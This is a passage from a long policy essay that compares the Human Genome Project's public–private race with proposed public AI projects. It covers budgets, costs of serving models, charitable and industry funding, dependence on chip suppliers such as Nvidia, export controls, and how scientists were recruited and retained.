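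This concentration caused political friction. Five American centres that had taken part in the pilot programmes got nothing in that round. André Rosenthal, who had fought the German government over data release, told *Science* that the announcement gave the impression that his group wasn't needed. But the consortium had a large existing budget that it could redirect, which few public AI projects have. Human sequencing had been only a small part of the programme.

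### The same sums for AI

AI costs also depend on what one counts. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the chips and energy for GPT-4's final training run had cost about $40 million, counting only the share of the chips' useful life that the run used. It also found that this cost had risen 2.4-fold a year for the largest models. If that rate has held since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a frontier run cost about $550 million in early 2026 (40 × 2.4³) and costs about $1 billion now. These figures are extrapolations, since laboratories rarely publish their costs. A single frontier run now probably costs more than the public draft of the genome, which cost nearly $600 million in today's money.

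The hardware for a training run costs far more than the run itself, because it can be used for other work afterwards. Epoch put the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware at $800 million, 20 times the cost of the run. The Centre for Future Generations noted in early 2025 that the EU capped computing investment in each of its AI factories, the smaller predecessors of its gigafactories, at €400 million. That would buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, while OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000. At the same price per chip, 100,000 would cost €8 billion. Companies are now building sites that draw a gigawatt or more, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that a gigawatt of capacity cost $50 billion to $60 billion.

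A laboratory also has to pay for experiments and failed attempts. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training, and that only a minority of this $5 billion went to the final training runs of models it released. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. That averages $120 billion a year over five years, though spending will presumably be lower in the early years.

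The cloud companies spend even more. Early in 2026 Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. The three forecasts add up to about $505 billion at the midpoints of the ranges.

The proposed CERN for AI would have €30–35 billion over three years, or €10–11.7 billion a year. When the Centre for Future Generations published its blueprint, this was a serious budget for frontier AI, well above OpenAI's total spending on compute the previous year. The table converts euros at $1.15 and divides each public sum by the private one.

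| Comparison | Public | Private | Public dollars per private dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome: whole US project against Perkin-Elmer's launch money | $2.7 billion | $300 million | 9.0 |
| Genome: US programme against Celera's research, fiscal years 1999–2001 | $1,071 million | $357 million | 3.0 |
| Genome: public draft against Celera's research to June 2000 | $300 million | $192 million | 1.6 |
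| Genome: NIH share of the draft against the same | $150–180 million | $192 million | 0.8–0.9 |
| AI: CERN for AI, per year, against OpenAI's compute in 2024 | $11.5–13.4 billion | $7 billion | 1.6–1.9 |
| AI: CERN for AI, per year, against OpenAI's planned yearly average | $11.5–13.4 billion | $120 billion | 0.1 |
| AI: CERN for AI, per year, against three cloud companies in 2026 | $11.5–13.4 billion | $505 billion | 0.02–0.03 |
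| AI: EU gigafactories, all funding, against the same | $34.5 billion | $505 billion | 0.07 |
| AI: EU gigafactories, public funding only, against the same | $11.5 billion | $505 billion | 0.02 |

The cloud companies' figures overstate their spending on frontier models, because they include warehouses, ordinary cloud services and chips that other firms rent. On the other hand, the gigafactory budget covers several years, while the companies' budgets cover one. OpenAI's planned average is probably the fairest match for Celera's research spending, and by that measure public projects have gone from a three-to-one advantage to a ten-to-one disadvantage.

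The CERN for AI is also only a proposal. The European Future AI Lab, which governments have agreed to set up, starts with a little over €1 billion, about enough for one frontier training run. Paying for that run would leave almost nothing for the experiments that come before it.

To regain a three-to-one spending advantage over OpenAI alone, a public project would need $360 billion a year, well above the EU's entire annual budget of about €190 billion. Matching OpenAI's planned average would cost $120 billion a year. The US government could afford that, since it spends about $7 trillion a year and devoted more than 4% of its budget to space at the height of the Apollo programme. A public AI project could therefore match its rival, but only with a political commitment on the scale of the moon landings. The genome project, which took about 0.02% of federal spending at its largest, never needed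 such a commitment.

Europe is also spreading its money thinly across seven gigafactories. If private money is divided in the same proportions as public money, each of the three larger sites will have about €6 billion, less than the €8 billion that 100,000 GB200 chips would have cost. The winning bidders are to rent their machines to many users, whereas the five genome centres all worked on one product.

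### Paying for every answer

Serving the genome to the public cost very little. McLaughlin's *Assembling the human genome and giving it away for free* reports that the free genome website Ensembl won more than £8 million in 2000 to cover five years. That is £1.6 million a year, about 3% of what the Sanger Centre received for a year of sequencing. Anyone who wanted to do heavy analysis could download the data and use their own computers, whereas Celera sold computing power as a service. Venter (2000) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter* that the company had built a centre with about 800 processors partly for this purpose.

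A language model uses a lot of computing every time someone asks it a question. Suppose a public service has ten million users, each of whom asks 20 questions a day and gets a 1,000-token reply to each, and running the model costs $1 per million tokens. The service produces 200 billion tokens a day, which costs $73 million a year. If each user instead had an agent that processed a million tokens a day, the bill would rise to $3.65 billion a year, several times the cost of training the model. The cost per token will probably fall, but people may then use more tokens.

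Economists call something a pure public good if nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. The published genome comes close, and so does a file of published weights. An impure public good has these properties only in part, like a free road that slows down when too many people drive on it. A running AI model is an impure public good at best, because a processor answering one person can't do the same work for someone else at the same time, and its operator can turn people away.

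A popular public AI service would therefore need a bigger budget every year, or it would have to ration access. The project could instead publish the weights and let others run them. This is closest to what the genome consortium did and by far the cheapest option, but users would have to pay the running costs. A government could cover those costs for some users, such as public hospitals and universities, without promising free answers to everybody.

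### The Wellcome Trust's money

The Wellcome Trust's funding decision in May 1998 was important partly because of its timing. News of Venter's company reached the genome laboratories on 8 May. On 13 May the trust's governors met to consider Sulston's request to double the Sanger Centre's share of the genome, from a sixth to a third. They agreed to an extra £110 million over seven years, bringing the trust's total to £205 million, according to the Sanger Centre's *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing* (1998). The trust also said it was ready to challenge patents based on DNA sequence alone and would discuss sequencing up to half the genome in Britain.

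Sulston's team had prepared the funding request long before anyone there knew of Celera, although it looked like a swift reply to the company. Michael Morgan, the trust official who had worked on it with them, at first feared that Venter's plan would lead to its rejection, because the governors might ask why they should pay for something a company was about to do. Sulston told the governors that the whole project could fall into commercial hands without a strong international presence. Celera may well have helped his case, since in 1995 the trust had not approved his plan to sequence a third of the genome.

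The new money averaged only £16 million a year, but it greatly improved morale. When Morgan and Sulston announced it two days later to a packed hall of genome scientists at Cold Spring Harbor, near New York, the audience stood and cheered. Waterston, who had considered the NIH too timid, thought the money allowed it to "stand up a little straighter". Sulston heard less talk afterwards of Congress ending the project. Any member of Congress who wanted to leave the genome to Celera now had to consider that another funder would continue the public work anyway.

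A charity could still give a public AI project some of this independence, but hardly on the same scale. A third of a CERN for AI would cost €3.3 billion to €3.9 billion a year. Wellcome, as the trust now calls itself, plans to spend £16 billion on all its work over the ten years to 2032, or about €1.8 billion a year. Its entire spending would cover only about half of that third. Current AI aims to raise an average of only $500 million a year over five years from governments, foundations and companies combined, and it has commitments for less than a fifth of the total.

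At least one charity, the OpenAI Foundation, has money on the right scale. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. But its wealth depends on the success of a company that a public frontier project would be trying to undercut, so it is unlikely to fund such a project the way the Wellcome Trust funded the Human Genome Project.

Foundations could do more by paying for smaller parts of a project that governments might drop, such as its public datasets or the staff who maintain its code. Some of the work could then continue through a bad budget year, although this funding would not be enough to keep a frontier model on schedule.

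### Why Merck paid for data it couldn't own

A company can pay for a commons out of self-interest, as Merck did. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) describes two ways drug companies responded when new firms tried to patent gene fragments in bulk. In 1993 SmithKline Beecham made a $125 million deal for exclusive access to one firm's collection. The next year Merck put an initial $10 million into producing gene fragments that anyone could use.

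By early 1996 the Merck Gene Index had added more than 220,000 sequences to the main public database of gene fragments, over 75% of the human sequences there, according to Human Genome News' *Collaborations Multiply Research, Commercial Benefits* (1996). Nobody, including Merck, had advance access. Merck had little to lose from sharing, because it made its money from medicines and expected to compete with other drug companies on those. Its initial payment was less than a tenth of SmithKline Beecham's, but SmithKline Beecham was paying for rights that its rivals would lack.

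Drug companies later did the same thing together. The SNP Consortium spent more than $50 million, most of it from companies, according to *Openness as infrastructure*, an article about sharing scientific data. The consortium set out to find 300,000 single-letter differences in DNA and released 1.8 million. Sturdy argues that the drug companies wanted to stop smaller biotechnology firms from gaining power over them, and weren't acting out of public spirit. That seems right, and it makes the precedent more useful, because a public AI project can't count on generosity from banks or carmakers.

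Companies that buy AI have a similar interest in cheap, reliable models from more than one supplier. Some are already helping to shape Cosine's model, though that is a private product. If 100 companies each paid $10 million, as Merck did at first, they would raise $1 billion. That would pay for roughly one frontier training run, and they would have to raise money again for the next model because models become outdated quickly.

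Each company would also be tempted to let the others pay. Suppose a bank spends $100 million a year on AI and a good public model would cut its bill by 20%. It would save $20 million a year, so a $10 million contribution looks worthwhile. But it would save the same amount if the other 99 companies paid and it didn't. Merck avoided this problem because the job was cheap enough for one company to start alone.

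AI customers also have less to fear than Merck did. A bank can switch from one AI company to another, but a drug company could not simply switch suppliers once a firm had patented a gene. Large customers would have a much stronger reason to pay for a public model if the AI companies merged or started competing with them in banking or medicine. For now, customers are more likely to pay for shared resources that no supplier provides well, such as tests of whether a model handles insurance claims correctly.

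### What a smaller budget can buy

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, asked for at least €30 billion, but it argues that the richest developer will not necessarily win. Its example is DeepSeek, which came close to the leading American models in early 2025 with much less money. The think tank thought newcomers had an opening because training after the first long run was becoming more important.

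DeepSeek's best-known cost figure is $5.6 million for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1. The figure excludes the price of buying the chips and, as the company stated, earlier research and experiments. People who quote it as the cost of catching up with OpenAI are comparing one training run with everything OpenAI spends, much as Venter mistakenly compared the cost of his draft with that of the entire public programme. DeepSeek's achievement was still impressive, and a public project could learn from the methods it published.

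Doing something a second time also costs less. NHGRI estimated that a second human genome of the same quality would have cost about $50 million in 2003, at most a tenth of the price of the first. A public AI project can likewise skip experiments whose results others have published. But a copy of last year's AI model has to compete with this year's models, whereas a second genome was just as useful a reference as the first.

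Merck's project is a better precedent for a small budget. Four years before Celera existed, it produced fragments of genes rather than trying to sequence the genome. The fragments were cheap to make, and they were what patent-seekers wanted. A public AI project could look for a similar gap, such as training data for languages that companies neglect or models that hospitals can inspect. OpenEuroLLM's budget is €37.4 million, so the €1 billion that might pay for one frontier training run would fund about 27 projects of that size.

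## Buying hardware from a company that backs the competitor

Much of a public project's budget goes to the companies that make its machines. The Human Genome Project bought most of its new sequencing machines from Celera's parent company, Perkin-Elmer, so some of the money meant to keep the genome public went to the owner of its competitor. Both sides complained about the arrangement, but it did the public project little lasting damage. Public AI projects are in a similar position today, since most of them run on chips from Nvidia, which has put tens of billions of dollars into private laboratories.

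### Perkin-Elmer on both sides

In 1993 Perkin-Elmer bought Applied Biosystems (ABI), whose sequencing machines were in almost every genome laboratory. Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Perkin-Elmer Eyes the Value Chain* reported that genomics companies had done well while Perkin-Elmer, which equipped them, had not, and that it would spend up to $1 billion on collaborations and acquisitions to capture more of the profit. Mike Hunkapiller, the head of ABI, thought of inviting Venter to run a new company. Collins did not learn that the maker of his laboratories' machines was Venter's partner until he met Venter at a Washington airport on 8 May 1998.

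The plan relied on a new machine, the ABI Prism 3700. Older models separated DNA fragments in slabs of gel that technicians had to prepare by hand. The 3700 ran 96 samples at once through capillaries, which are fine tubes filled with gel, and needed much less attention. It cost about $300,000. Sulston says Celera was to have 230 of them, while BioCentury's *Sequencing* gives the number as 300.

The public laboratories wanted the same machine. In about a month in the spring of 1999, the Whitehead Institute, Baylor and Washington University ordered 162, according to Drug Discovery Online's *Human Genome Project Labs to Utilize Perkin-Elmer DNA Analyzer* (1999). At $300,000 each, that is $48.6 million, or about 60% of the $81.6 million that the NIH had just awarded the three centres. Sulston says Whitehead ordered 125, which at full price would have cost more than its entire award, so the centres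 may have paid less or spread the cost. Sulston's own centre at first ordered 30.

Tony White, Perkin-Elmer's chief executive, told Forbes that announcing Celera had "set off an arms race" in which everyone, including the government, had to buy his company's equipment. Perkin-Elmer stood to benefit whether the public project quit or fought back, since it would either own the only human genome database or sell the project 3700s and the costly chemicals they consumed.

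### Why the dependence did little harm

ABI could barely keep up with the orders, and Hunkapiller heard complaints from each side that he was favouring the other. The public laboratories did get their machines, though that doesn't prove he was fair. BioCentury's *Chasing the sequencing dollar* (1999) gives the 3700's capacity as about 500,000 bases a day. The 192 machines that the four centres ordered could therefore read about 96 million bases a day, close to Celera's target of 100 million. Perkin-Elmer had sold the public side enough equipment to cancel most of the advantage held by Celera, its own subsidiary.

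The company had good financial reasons to supply the public laboratories, since refusing would have put its instrument business at risk to protect Celera's much smaller database business. The instrument business had sales of $940 million in the 1998 fiscal year and more than $1 billion in the year after Celera's launch. In April 2000 Celera had five major database clients, as The Washington Times (2000) reported, and their subscriptions totaled between $25 million and $75 million a year.

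Celera's share price, as well as its subscriptions, might well have made its parent company want to slow the public project. Investors were so enthusiastic about Celera that its share sale in March 2000 raised slightly more than the instrument business's total sales in fiscal 1998. But the public centres had placed their big orders almost a year before that. Perkin-Elmer had also given the two businesses separate shares in 1999, each meant to follow the results of one business, so investors in the instrument business had no reason to welcome lost sales.

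### The competing sequencer that public money helped create

The public laboratories could also buy a similar 96-capillary sequencer, called MegaBACE, from a small engineering company named Molecular Dynamics. MegaBACE had reached customers first. Molecular Dynamics began testing it at three sites in June 1997 and had sold 40 by the end of that year.

The US government had helped pay to develop the sequencer. The Advanced Technology Program, a federal scheme that shared the cost of risky industrial research, put $28.8 million into a $60.3 million project by Molecular Dynamics and Affymetrix. The program's status report, *Affymetrix–GE Healthcare*, says that Molecular Dynamics would not have started the research without the award. The project was supposed to produce a handheld device for testing blood samples. The companies never made it, but the sequencer came out of their work on its components.

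Competition from MegaBACE led ABI to release the 3700 much sooner than planned, according to the same report. This helped both the public laboratories and Celera, whose three-year timetable depended on fast machines. Federal money for a second supplier may therefore have let Celera challenge the federal project sooner.

MegaBACE's contribution to the public sequence is uncertain. Its makers estimated that it had read about 30% of the human genome, but both they and the program that had funded them had an interest in a high figure. BioCentury found in August 1999 that buyers preferred the 3700, even though MegaBACE was technically similar and cheaper. Sulston's centre had also chosen the 3700 after trying the alternatives. Even so, a supplier that knows its customers can buy a comparable machine elsewhere has to be careful about prices and delivery dates.

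Public money had also funded Perkin-Elmer's research. Before Celera existed, the company signed a $6.8 million agreement with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to develop faster sequencing instruments. Sandburg reported in BioWorld that the Department of Energy would contribute $2 million and Perkin-Elmer the rest, mostly in cash. The department could have asked for guarantees in return, such as equal supply terms for public laboratories, but there is no sign that it did.

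### Sulston and the closed files

The scientists had already argued with ABI over software. When Sulston and Waterston began using its machines on the nematode genome around 1990, ABI wanted customers to analyse the results with its own programs. These could display the raw signal from which the machine had worked out each base, but could not export it in a form that the laboratories' own assembly software could use, so staff had to leaf through bound printouts to check doubtful bases.

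ABI was negotiating to sell the laboratories a key to the files, but Sulston didn't want one because the company could later take it away. One summer Sunday he worked out from printouts how the files stored the data, and within days his colleagues had written their own display program. Sulston and his colleagues then told other customers what was going on, in case ABI changed the files to lock them out again. The company soon agreed to keep its formats public.

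That settled who controlled the data, but changing machines was still hard. The 3700 used different chemistry from the older ABI models and needed new ways of preparing samples. In autumn 1999 the Sanger Centre had so much trouble getting its new equipment to work that it nearly lost its contract with the SNP Consortium, even though it was only moving from one ABI machine to another.

A buyer can depend on a supplier for the price it pays, for its place in the queue when machines are scarce, and for software that makes switching suppliers expensive. A public AI project depends on chip makers in all three ways, but to different degrees.

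### Paying Nvidia's price

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI accelerators. SentiSense's market summary *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand* gives estimates of Nvidia's share from about 70% to 86% and cites the research firm IDC's figure of 81% for 2026. Nvidia's gross margin has been around 70% or more in recent years.

If the consortia that build the EU's gigafactories spent half of their planned €30 billion on Nvidia hardware, at a 70% gross margin, Nvidia's gross profit would be €10.5 billion. That is slightly more than the EU and national governments plan to contribute in total.

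High prices don't necessarily put a public project further behind OpenAI, which also runs mainly on Nvidia chips and rents most of them on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google is in a better position because it designs its own accelerators, called TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of these chips. Google still pays its manufacturing partners but avoids Nvidia's margin, much as Perkin-Elmer could equip Celera without paying an outside supplier's profit.

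Some of Nvidia's profit ends up with private laboratories. The company spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). It has put nearly $50 billion into frontier laboratories to date, including $30 billion into OpenAI in February (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years*). It has also invested in Anthropic.

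Despite these sums, Nvidia's incentives are closer to Perkin-Elmer's than they might seem. Its revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion, more than twice its total investment in the laboratories. A public project that bought chips to compete with OpenAI would slightly reduce the value of one of Nvidia's investments but increase its sales. Critics of the investments mostly worry that Nvidia may be paying for the demand for its own chips. If that demand collapsed, hardware might become much cheaper for a public project.

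Google has less reason to be neutral than Perkin-Elmer, whose main business was instruments. Google does rent TPUs to Anthropic, a direct competitor, but chips are a sideline for Google, which has its own frontier models to train and a search business to defend.

### Getting chips when they are scarce

Public AI projects are small customers for Nvidia, whereas the public genome centres were among ABI's most important customers in 1999. Four or five companies have accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The EU's total public contribution to the gigafactories, spread over several years, equals about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter.

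Large customers can also commit earlier, sometimes with Nvidia's help. By October 2026 Nvidia had guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including $105 billion for one data-centre project in Ohio. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said the company would help finance selected customers' data centres after looking closely at their plans. That makes commercial sense, but it gives Nvidia some say over which buyers can afford to build.

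On the other hand, Nvidia's biggest customers are trying to depend on it less. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own accelerators, which gives Nvidia a reason to cultivate other buyers, and governments are an obvious choice. In August 2025 Nvidia said it expected more than $20 billion in revenue that financial year from what it calls sovereign AI, meaning national projects both public and private. Public supercomputers have been getting large numbers of its chips.

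| Public machine | Location | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Alps | Switzerland | About 10,750 from Nvidia |
| Jupiter | Germany | About 24,000 from Nvidia |
| Isambard-AI | UK | About 5,450 from Nvidia |
| LUMI | Finland | About 11,900 from AMD |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | Nearly 38,000 from AMD |
| El Capitan | Livermore, US | About 44,000 from AMD |
| Aurora | Argonne, US | About 63,700 from Intel |
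| Solstice (announced 2025) | Argonne, US | 100,000 from Nvidia |

The US Department of Energy has ordered from three chip makers, so public buyers can do without Nvidia. European projects are less varied in their suppliers. Constantin describes Cosine's planned British model as a way to reduce reliance on American technology, but Cosine will train it on Isambard-AI, which uses American chips.

Choosing another chip designer also provides less protection than MegaBACE did, because a project that switches from Nvidia to AMD still has to wait for many of the same parts. Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for their most advanced chips. Their accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, and three companies make most of it. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that, by IDC's estimate, supply agreements and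 locked-in AI orders take up about half of the world's available memory capacity.

The cloud companies also own most of the world's existing AI compute. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A public project that can't buy chips could rent them from one of these companies, several of which build competing models. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's compute. If the project rented from Google and Google ran short, Google would have to choose between the project and its own researchers.

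### Export controls

Sulston could order American sequencers for a laboratory near Cambridge without worrying that the US government might block the shipment. European AI projects can't be as sure of getting American chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Switzerland, where Apertus was in development, and EU members such as Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, just before companies had to comply.

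The limits would have allowed a machine like Alps but might have blocked a frontier project. The episode also showed that the US government was willing to ration chips to friendly countries, and no contract with Nvidia would protect a buyer from such rationing.

Current US controls focus on China. Since 19 November 2026 the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A public computing centre in Europe that sold spare computing time would have to check who was buying it. The rule may also reduce the supply of open models. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to such centres entirely. With fewer strong Chinese open models, a public model would face less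 competition, but its developers would also have fewer models to build on.

### Software that makes it expensive to leave

Nvidia introduced CUDA, a system for programming its chips, in 2007, and developers have since written and tuned a great deal of code for it. Most AI researchers never write CUDA code, because they use free frameworks such as PyTorch that also run on other chips. But a large training run needs specially tuned code to move data between thousands of processors and to do the calculations that take most of the time. That code may work badly, or not at all, on another company's hardware.

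A public project can keep the ability to switch chip suppliers if it plans to from the start, and this is easier than one might expect. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, trained its first OLMo models on both Nvidia chips and the AMD chips in the LUMI supercomputer to check that its code worked on both, and the results were nearly identical. Marin has trained its models on Google's TPUs. These models were small by frontier standards, and a larger run would expose more problems.

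A public AI project could not simply repeat Sulston's solution, because Nvidia's licence forbids customers to reverse-engineer the output of its CUDA tools to run it on other companies' chips. ABI gave in because its customers could decode the files and were talking to each other. CUDA users gain more from publishing code written without any dependence on Nvidia than from trying to decode its output.

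A finished model is easier to move to different hardware. Anyone with its weights can run it on any suitable chip once someone has adapted the software. So even if a project depends heavily on Nvidia for training, the hospitals and universities that use its model don't need Nvidia chips to run it.

### When the supplier pays for a public model

In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia agreed to support Ai2 with $152 million over five years to build fully open models for scientific research. The foundation is providing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, including its latest computing systems and software. Nvidia is paying for about half of a public project while owning shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

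Nvidia has sound commercial reasons to do this. Free models make chips more useful, because everyone who downloads a model needs hardware to run it. Scientists who learn to work on Nvidia's systems are also likely to ask their universities for more of them. The $77 million is a small sum for Nvidia, which at its 2026 rate spends that much on other companies' shares about every nine hours.

In return, Ai2 gets compute that would otherwise have taken most of the grant, and because the models and data will be open, Nvidia can't withdraw what Ai2 has already published. The risk is to the next project. After five years on donated Nvidia systems, Ai2 may find it harder to use anything else. If Nvidia doesn't renew its support, the foundation would have to roughly double its contribution to keep the work at the same level.

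We can learn little from the agreement about how Nvidia would treat a public project that threatened its private customers. Ai2 can't train a frontier model on about $30 million a year, so OpenAI has no reason to object. Nvidia also publishes its own family of open models, Nemotron, and would presumably become less generous if Ai2's models began to displace them.

Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, object to a similar arrangement at the National AI Research Resource, which they say isn't truly public because it relies on dominant AI companies for computing power. Their objection seems too strict for Ai2, which receives hardware from one company but decides what to build and gives away the results. It applies better to a programme that mainly hands out credit for a company's cloud, since researchers lose access when the credit stops.

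### When the genome outcome would repeat

A supplier that backs the competitor is unlikely to do a public project serious harm if:

- it earns much more from selling hardware than it could gain from the competitor's success;
- it can expand production quickly enough to serve both sides;
- the project can buy a comparable machine from someone else;
- the project controls its own data and code;
- the supplier's government permits the sale.

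Perkin-Elmer met all of these conditions by 1999, though it barely met the one on production. Nvidia meets the first, and a careful project can arrange the fourth for itself. Production is the weak point because it depends on memory makers and TSMC as well as on Nvidia. AMD is an alternative at the scale of a national supercomputer. It is less clear whether it would be one for a project that needed hundreds of thousands of chips, especially since AMD is also tied to a private laboratory. In October 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI on a huge scale and gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about 10% of AMD's shares if the two companies meet certain targets.

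### Second suppliers, long contracts and public chips

Buying from two suppliers costs more at first, because engineers have to maintain code for both. Sulston and Waterston did this on a small scale when they started sequencing the nematode, ordering one ABI machine and one from the Swedish company Pharmacia for each laboratory. A public AI project could train its smaller models on a second maker's chips. Both the project and Nvidia's sales staff would then know how long a switch would take.

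Long contracts protect buyers from shortages, which is why OpenAI relies on them, but they risk leaving buyers paying for old hardware. If each year's new chips do 30% more work for the same money, then by the fifth year of a fixed-price contract, a new customer would get nearly three times as much computing per euro as the buyer under contract (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9). A contract that lets the buyer move to newer chips would be worth a higher price.

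Governments can also fund the development of new chips, as they helped to fund MegaBACE. In 2017 the US Department of Energy committed $258 million over three years to research by six computer companies, including AMD, Intel and Nvidia. The companies had to add their own money. About five years later, AMD chips went into the department's Frontier supercomputer. It helped that the companies already made processors and that the department was ready to buy the result.

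Europe started with less and has had more difficulty. Its processor programme began in 2018, and the resulting chip, Rhea1, ran years late. Rhea1 is also a general-purpose processor, so Jupiter would still need Nvidia's accelerators for AI. A new European accelerator would face the same memory shortage and dependence on outside manufacturers. A project that needs to train a model in 2027 or 2028 would probably benefit more from paying to make open software run well on existing AMD chips.

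### Separating suppliers from model developers

Sitaraman and Pascal want the law to keep chip makers, cloud providers and model developers separate. They compare this with old American rules that barred railways from owning companies whose goods they carried, such as coal producers. Without such rules, a railway that owned a coal company could overcharge that company's competitors or refuse to serve them. They also propose a milder rule requiring suppliers to serve all customers on equal terms.

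Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, replies that owning several stages of production has often been a handicap. His example is Intel, which designs and manufactures chips and has fallen behind Nvidia, which outsources manufacturing. He adds that coal and railways are useful separately, while a data centre is useless without chips. He also points out that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation have run successful supercomputers for decades by working with contractors.

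The last point is the strongest, because the department's machines show that an able public buyer can get good terms without owning or breaking up its suppliers. The Intel example is less convincing, because a company that loses money in the long run by entering its customers' business can still do them a lot of damage during a shortage. If Perkin-Elmer had withheld the 3700 in 1999, Celera's later decline would have done little to help the public laboratories. Google also shows that supplying customers while competing with them can work very well.

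Neither side of this exchange considers that strict separation could weaken competition. Google could afford to develop TPUs because its own services needed them, and TPUs are now among the few serious alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Forcing Google to choose between chips and models might leave Nvidia with less competition. In 1998 a separation rule would have stopped Perkin-Elmer from owning Celera, and the public project might then not have moved its deadline forward from 2005. A ban on ownership might also not apply to Nvidia, which holds minority stakes in laboratories but doesn't control them.

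The equal-treatment rule fits the genome complaints better, because the centres wanted to know that ABI wasn't sending their machines to Celera. But it would be hard to enforce, because suppliers normally give discounts for large orders and a regulator would struggle to tell an ordinary delay from a deliberate one. Public buyers could get some of the same protection from contracts that set delivery dates, penalise missed ones, and require open software interfaces. They would be most likely to get these terms if they bought together, as EuroHPC's members already do for supercomputers. ABI, after all, opened its file formats once its customers had begun sharing information with each other.

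## Hiring and keeping scientists against private pay

Unlike public laboratories, Celera could give its staff share options. The consortium still kept its leading scientists throughout the race. Pay seems to have mattered less than one might expect, partly because the best-known people who left public science for Celera did so after funders or journals had rejected their ideas.

### Whom Celera recruited

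Craig Venter joined the NIH in 1984. In 1991 he asked its genome programme to fund a quick way of finding genes by sequencing short fragments of them, but the reviewers refused. Time reported that he was also unhappy with the agency's bureaucracy, limited funds and sniping. In July 1992 he left to set up a nonprofit, The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR), with $70 million from an investment company. His colleague Mark Adams went with him and later took charge of building Celera's sequencing factory.

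The move also made Venter rich. Sulston recounts that the investors created a company to sell TIGR's discoveries and that Venter had shares in it from the start. The company's deal to give SmithKline Beecham exclusive access made him a multimillionaire almost overnight. We can't tell how much the prospect of wealth influenced him, but he had first tried to do the work with public money.

Gene Myers, a computer scientist at the University of Arizona, had a similar experience when he and the geneticist Jim Weber proposed sequencing the human genome by the method that Celera later used. Myers recalled in an interview (Zierler 2023, *Gene Myers*) that *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell* all rejected their paper. *Genome Research* published it only alongside a critique by Phil Green, a leading programmer on the public side. Myers then suggested a trial on the fruit fly, but nobody would pay for it.

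When Venter announced his new company, Myers phoned him at once. Myers thought Perkin-Elmer was spending $300 million to find out whether his own idea worked. He had to learn what stock options were before he could negotiate. He arranged a leave of absence from Arizona with a right to return, which reduced his risk. A public trial of his idea on the fruit fly would have been fairly cheap, since the fly's genome is less than a tenth the size of the human one, and it might have kept him on the public side.

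Celera's other leading scientists included the Nobel laureate Hamilton Smith, who had worked with Venter at TIGR. None of these people came from the consortium's large sequencing centres. Nobody seems to have counted the technicians and programmers who moved between the two sides, so there may have been losses that don't appear in the histories.

Many of the recruits didn't stay in industry for long. Myers left for Berkeley after four years. Venter and much of his team moved to a new nonprofit, according to *Craig Venter Reflections* (2026), a blog post by a former employee of another genomics company.

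### How the consortium kept its leaders

Frederick Bourke, the investor who tried to hire Sulston and Waterston, offered them share options and salaries that Sulston considered enormous. They took the offer seriously because they doubted that public funders would pay for the rest of the nematode genome. By January 1992 they had realised that Bourke had little interest in the nematode and wanted to patent human sequence, and they turned him down.

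They also used the offer to get more money for their research. Waterston wrote to James Watson, then head of the American genome programme, that their basic problem was a lack of funds. Watson warned the Medical Research Council in Britain that it might lose Sulston. Within two years, without anyone having to match Bourke's salaries, the council had given £10 million for work on the nematode, the Wellcome Trust had agreed to fund a large new centre, and the NIH had expanded Waterston's laboratory.

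The episode may have helped push Watson out of his job. Bourke complained about him to the head of the NIH, who opened an inquiry into Watson's shareholdings. It found nothing he hadn't declared, but he resigned in April 1992. Sulston thinks Watson's argument with the NIH head over gene patents was probably the more serious cause. Francis Collins, Watson's successor, was reluctant to leave his own research and came only after the NIH agreed to provide facilities for it.

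Eric Lander ran one of the project's largest centres and co-founded a company, Millennium Pharmaceuticals, so he didn't have to choose between public research and private wealth. Sulston worried that such arrangements created conflicts of interest, since a company wants exclusive control of what it sells. But these arrangements also let a public project keep people who might otherwise have left.

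Sulston cared more about free release than about pay. He told the Wellcome Trust that he would resign if he couldn't publish the data freely. A project that recruits people by promising openness can therefore lose them if it breaks that promise.

### What Celera's options were worth

Published accounts of the race include few salaries for either side but more detail about shares. When Perkin-Elmer (1998) announced the new company, it said it would keep about 80% and give the rest, as shares and options, to Venter, TIGR, other managers and employees.

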